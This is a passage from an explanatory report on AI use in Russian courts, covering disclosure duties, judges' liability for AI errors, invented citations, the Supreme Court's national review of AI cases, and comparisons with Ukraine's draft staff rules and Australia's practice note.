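The parties to a case probably cannot rely on the Concept to enforce these standards. Krasnov approved it by a Supreme Court order, so it can guide the Court's staff and determine which kinds of systems the courts acquire. But a judge deciding a case is subject only to the Constitution and federal law. If a district judge used a public chatbot, the losing party would have to show a breach of the procedure code, not just of the Concept.

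### Does a court have to disclose its use of AI?

Point 42 of Resolution No. 15 requires the parties, but not the court, to disclose AI evidence. Boris would have to mention that he had cleaned up his father's recording with AI, but the judge would not have to tell him that AI had summarised the recording.

Kunev plans a log of exchanges with the courts' AI services. It would help the Court investigate a mistake, but the parties may never see it. A judge's questions to an AI system could reveal the judge's thinking, so a court could withhold the log to protect the secrecy of deliberations. The Court could avoid this problem by disclosing only that a judge had used AI, and for what task.

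A duty to disclose AI use that was designed for ordinary cases would not cover a Plenum resolution, which has no parties to inform. Gorshkov seems to have mentioned AI voluntarily. There is also no way to appeal against a resolution on the grounds that the research behind it was poor.

Someone who has lost a case because of the Plenum's reading of a statute, and has exhausted the ordinary appeals, can challenge that reading indirectly by asking the Constitutional Court to review the statute. The court considers both the statute's literal wording and the meaning that official interpretation has given it. But it would examine whether that meaning violates the Constitution, not whether the drafters missed a group of rulings. If a badly researched clarification is constitutional, only the Plenum or parliament can correct it.

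### Who pays for a mistake?

In an ordinary case, the main remedy for an AI error is an appeal. Under the 1992 law on the status of judges, a judge can be held personally liable for a decision only if a criminal court has found them guilty of abuse or of knowingly giving an unjust judgment. Under Article 1070 of the Civil Code, compensation for harm caused by a judgment generally requires a criminal conviction too.

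A judge who failed to notice an invented ruling would rarely meet that test, because they would not have known the judgment was wrong. Discipline is more likely. Panels of judges can reprimand a colleague or, for serious breaches, remove them from office. But discipline does not compensate the losing party, who has to pay for the appeal and may get back only part of the cost.

Protecting judges in this way makes sense, since a judge who could be sued over every mistake would be easy to intimidate. But it makes "the judge is responsible" a weaker statement than it sounds. In practice, it means that a higher court can overturn the ruling and that the judge cannot blame the software.

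All the judges who vote for a Plenum resolution share responsibility for it. None of them would owe compensation to people who lost cases because of a mistaken clarification.

### The Krasnodar ruling

In autumn 2025, judges in Krasnodar, in southern Russia, upheld a ruling that appeared to have been written with AI tools. Scottish Legal News covered the case in one sentence, which does not name the court, describe the allegations or explain why the challenge failed. The article also does not mention an admission by the judge or any other proof that AI was used.

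If it was a civil case, the outcome would not be surprising. Article 330 of the Civil Procedure Code lets an appeal court overturn a judgment if the first court got the facts or the law wrong or seriously breached procedure, but it does not list the use of AI as a ground. The same article forbids overturning a judgment that is correct in substance for purely formal reasons. An appellant would therefore have to show that the AI had caused a real error, such as a wrong date that made a claim look late.

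This approach makes sense for the parties, who gain little from a new trial with the same outcome. It is also hard to prove that AI wrote a text, since many judges used stock phrases long before language models existed. The drawback is that a judge who relies on AI without checking it faces no consequences as long as the result happens to be right. That may be what happened in Krasnodar, but the judges there may equally have found no sign that anyone had used AI.

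### The clarification that did not exist

Parties can also submit invented sources, such as the made-up clarification that Ведомости reported on 9 September 2026. The Supreme Court reportedly responded by advising advocates to check their documents, which does not punish anyone.

Advice to advocates, who are members of the bar, would not reach everyone who might make this mistake, because representatives in civil cases before district courts and justices of the peace do not have to be advocates or even have a law degree. People without legal training are probably the most likely to trust a chatbot's convincing answer.

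The article appeared five days after the law began to describe clarifications as "guiding". That word can make an invented clarification look even more authoritative to a judge who doesn't check it. Checking is easy because a real Plenum resolution has a number and a date, and the Court publishes it on its website. When a party cites a clarification, the other side also has good reason to look it up. But when a judge's own draft contains an invented one, nobody has the same chance to object before the ruling comes out.

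Stanislav Kravchenko, the head of Ukraine's Supreme Court, said in November 2026 that Ukrainian courts were also repeatedly receiving AI-generated claims and appeals that cited non-existent rulings or laws, according to Закон і Бізнес.

### The first national review of AI cases

On 27 May 2026, six days after the Plenum adopted Resolution No. 15, the Supreme Court announced a review of court cases involving AI, which it called "the first such analysis to be conducted nationwide", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Supreme Court to Launch First Comprehensive Review of AI Legal Cases* (2026). The Court wants to know how often AI is the subject of a dispute or an offence. It plans to issue clarifications afterwards but gave no completion date.

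The scope is very broad. According to the law firm KKMP's *The Supreme Court will compile a summary of case law*, the review covers:

- compensation for harm caused by AI decisions, and whom the injured person should sue
- defamation with AI-generated material, including deepfakes
- intellectual property, including the training of AI on works without their authors' consent
- challenges to government decisions based on AI recommendations
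- offences recorded by video analytics and facial recognition
- crimes involving deepfakes, and fraud with chatbots
- how courts treat documents and expert opinions generated by AI
- appeals arguing that a judge used AI to make a decision

The last item is the most relevant to judges. If the Court finds several such appeals, it could tell lower courts when a judge's use of AI is grounds for overturning a ruling. Appeal courts now have to work this out from rules that do not mention AI.

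But the review will probably miss most cases in which judges used AI. Rulings do not normally mention the software used to prepare them, so the Court can find only those cases where someone became suspicious and complained. A low number of appeals would not show that judges rarely use AI, because the parties may not notice when they do.

Dmitry Efimov, a deputy head of the Court's division for analysing case law, presented the first findings on 19 June at a meeting at the upper house of parliament. Парламентская газета reported him as saying that courts were already hearing cases involving AI but that the case law was still fragmentary. He did not say how many cases there were, but said the review would show the number and where the law conflicted, so that the Court could give clarifications.

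Efimov gave the example of a man charged with distributing drugs who denied acting as part of an organised group, arguing that AI could have played the part of its other members. This would matter for the sentence, because Russian law punishes drug dealing by an organised group more severely. If the defendant had dealt only with an automated account, the prosecution would have to show that people were behind it. Those who drafted older clarifications had no reason to consider this question.

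### Should courts use AI for drafting?

Public debate about AI in Russian courts is mostly about judges' work on individual cases. Many of the arguments also apply to Plenum resolutions, though some are weaker there and others stronger.

One objection is that if the drafters keep secret which tool they used, and for what, outsiders can't tell where to look for mistakes. Fetisova's April proposal on AI evidence applied a similar idea to the parties. Krasnov's emphasis on human decisions suggests the reply that the judges who approve a text are its authors, whatever tools their staff used. That is reasonable for the wording of a rule, which a judge can read and evaluate, but less so for the research, which the judge can't assess from the wording.

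A second worry is that judges may delegate decisions without noticing. The Concept identifies weaker judicial independence as a risk, but its targets may add to that risk. Парламентская газета reported that by 2030, judges should approve at least 80% of drafts without substantial changes. If this refers to AI drafts, as Life.ru reports, and AI generates the planned 30–50% of all drafts, then at least 24–40% of all drafts would be written by AI and approved without substantial changes.

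A high approval rate could mean that the drafts are good or that judges have stopped reading them carefully, and the target does not distinguish between the two. The target might also put pressure on judges who reject many drafts, although Krasnov wants judges to be able to disagree with AI. The Concept also aims for more than 90% accuracy in analysing evidence and finding contradictions, which would still allow the AI to get almost one item in ten wrong.

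Krasnov's answer is to train judges. Вести reports that judges at the University of Justice already practise on a case in which one side submits a video made or altered with AI. The courts could do the same with drafts by giving judges texts with deliberate errors and counting how many errors they find. That count would be better evidence of human control than the share of drafts judges approve.

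A shared AI system could also spread one mistake to every court, and a Plenum resolution could then turn that mistake into official guidance. Kunev accepts part of this objection, since he said that invented sources are especially harmful in the justice system. Krasnov hopes that AI will make case law more uniform. Uniformity is valuable when the common answer is right, because courts in Kazan and Irkutsk should decide similar cases on the same grounds.

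Consultation is the best available protection against this, though Gorshkov did not present it as a check on the AI. Appeals in ordinary cases have no similar process, so in this respect a resolution is safer than a judgment.

The fourth objection is dependence on a supplier. The Concept recognises this risk for foreign products, and Krasnov's reply is to use Russian technology. That would protect the courts from sanctions or a foreign company's decision to withdraw a service, but they could still become dependent on a Russian company. If that company were Sberbank, which hosted the Court's October session on AI, the courts would be relying on a bank that regularly sues borrowers. If its model summarised those borrowers' objections for the judge, the borrowers could reasonably ask who had tested it for bias.

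Supporters most often cite workload. Momotov described AI as a way to ease the pressure on overloaded and understaffed courts. Elena Galyashina, a professor at Kutafin Moscow State Law University, told Вести that the Concept was a progressive decision that would remove routine work, and that it took people's possible fears into account. Given the caseload Krasnov reported in February, workload is a strong argument for tools that check fees or prepare minutes.

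The time-saving argument is much weaker for Plenum resolutions. The Plenum had reached only No. 17 by 21 May 2026, and some of those resolutions were short administrative measures. The drafters of Resolution No. 15 had a lot of material to read, but they had far more than 20 minutes to produce their guidance. Saving them some time would not justify a less reliable text that thousands of judges will have to follow. A better reason to use AI is to find rulings that people would otherwise have missed.

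### What Ukraine's draft rules would allow

Ukraine's Supreme Court has drafted much more detailed rules than those known from the Russian Concept. *Положення про використання технологій штучного інтелекту працівниками Апарату Верховного Суду* (2026), a draft for public discussion, applies to the Court's staff. An earlier version, which appears in the judge Yan Bernaziuk's training slides, *Основні принципи відповідального використання ШІ у системі правосуддя* (2025), seems to have come from a Supreme Court working group.

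Staff could use AI to summarise published case law so that courts apply the law consistently, and to search for legal positions and group them by subject (Article 17). They could also use it for first drafts of reviews and research notes. The uses Gorshkov described, collecting and processing information, would easily fit within this list.

Article 19 prohibits staff from using AI to draft court rulings automatically, assess evidence, recommend how to resolve a dispute or predict a judge's decision. This differs most sharply from the Russian plan, which relies on AI for drafting.

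The draft does not cover judges. Article 16 of Ukraine's Code of Judicial Ethics covers their use of AI, as Bernaziuk (2026) explains in *Штучний інтелект у правосудді*. They may use it only if it does not affect their independence or impartiality, does not concern the assessment of evidence or decision-making, and does not break the law.

The draft's rules on checking are unusually practical. An employee must personally check that each source exists, that the quotation is correct and that the law or ruling is still valid (Article 11). If AI summarises a large collection of rulings, the employee must also check a sample to see whether the result is representative. Anyone who finds that the system systematically omits relevant positions must stop relying on the result and report the problem. This would address the risk of missing a minority line of rulings, though the draft does not specify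 the sample size.

Article 26 also prohibits leading questions to an AI system. For example, an employee could not ask for rulings that support the Court's preferred reading. Few AI rules address this problem, and the Russian Court could adopt this one without buying new software.

When staff use AI substantially in a research note or a review of case law for a judge, they must tell the judge (Article 27). Spelling checks and formatting do not count as substantial use. Staff remain responsible for the content and cannot pass that responsibility to the reader. For documents that leave the Court, staff must keep an internal record of any substantial use of AI, but the public learns about it only if the law, the rules or the head of the Court's staff requires it (Article 14).

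An employee who copies AI text into an official document without checking it may face discipline, but reporting their own mistake in good faith counts in their favour (Articles 9 and 37). This is sensible because it encourages staff to admit errors so the Court can correct them.

The draft also bars staff from using AI to profile judges, and bars the Court from using its logs as a hidden way to assess employees (Articles 7 and 21). Kunev gave a weaker assurance in October, saying that AI analysis of overturned rulings would study trends and not judge an individual's work by a single indicator. His statement leaves open whether court leaders could use several indicators, or see that a judge often ignores the AI's suggestions.

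Article 3 of the Ukrainian text is hard to apply. It bars staff from using AI in ways that directly or indirectly affect the content of the Court's final legal positions, but case-law summaries are meant to help judges form those positions. An employee who followed Article 3 literally could hardly do the research that Article 17 permits. The drafters probably wanted to stop AI from choosing the answer, and if so, they should have written that in Article 3.

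### What Australia regulates instead

The Federal Court of Australia released a practice note on generative AI in April 2026. It covers the use of AI in proceedings before the Court, not the internal work of court staff. *GenAI*, from the legal blog barnoldlaw (2026), describes the note's guidance on responsible use, accountability and disclosure. The note recognises the technology's benefits but calls for particular caution with pleadings, submissions, evidence and confidential material.

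| | Russia | Ukraine's draft | Australia's practice note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main scope | Court AI services under the Concept; parties' evidence under Resolution No. 15 | Supreme Court staff | Proceedings before the Federal Court |
| Tasks | AI may draft documents, but the judge decides | Research allowed; automatic drafting of rulings banned | Responsible use, with particular care in four areas |
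| Checking | The judge checks facts and legal references | Staff check original sources and test samples | Guidance on responsible use and accountability |
| Disclosure | Parties disclose AI evidence to the court | Staff tell the judge and keep internal records | Guidance on disclosure obligations in proceedings |

The Australian note covers pleadings and submissions as well as evidence, while point 42 of Resolution No. 15 covers only information about facts. A broader Russian rule could have covered the representative who cited an invented clarification. Disclosure would have given the judge a reason to look up the source, though it would not have exposed the mistake by itself.

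For a Plenum resolution, the Ukrainian approach is more useful because it applies to research inside a court. If the Russian Supreme Court adopted it, the staff preparing a resolution would have to tell the judges which summaries AI had helped to write and confirm that they had checked the sources. The Plenum would know this before it voted. Lower courts and the public would still learn about the use of AI only if someone like Gorshkov mentioned it or the Court published a note on its methods with the resolution.
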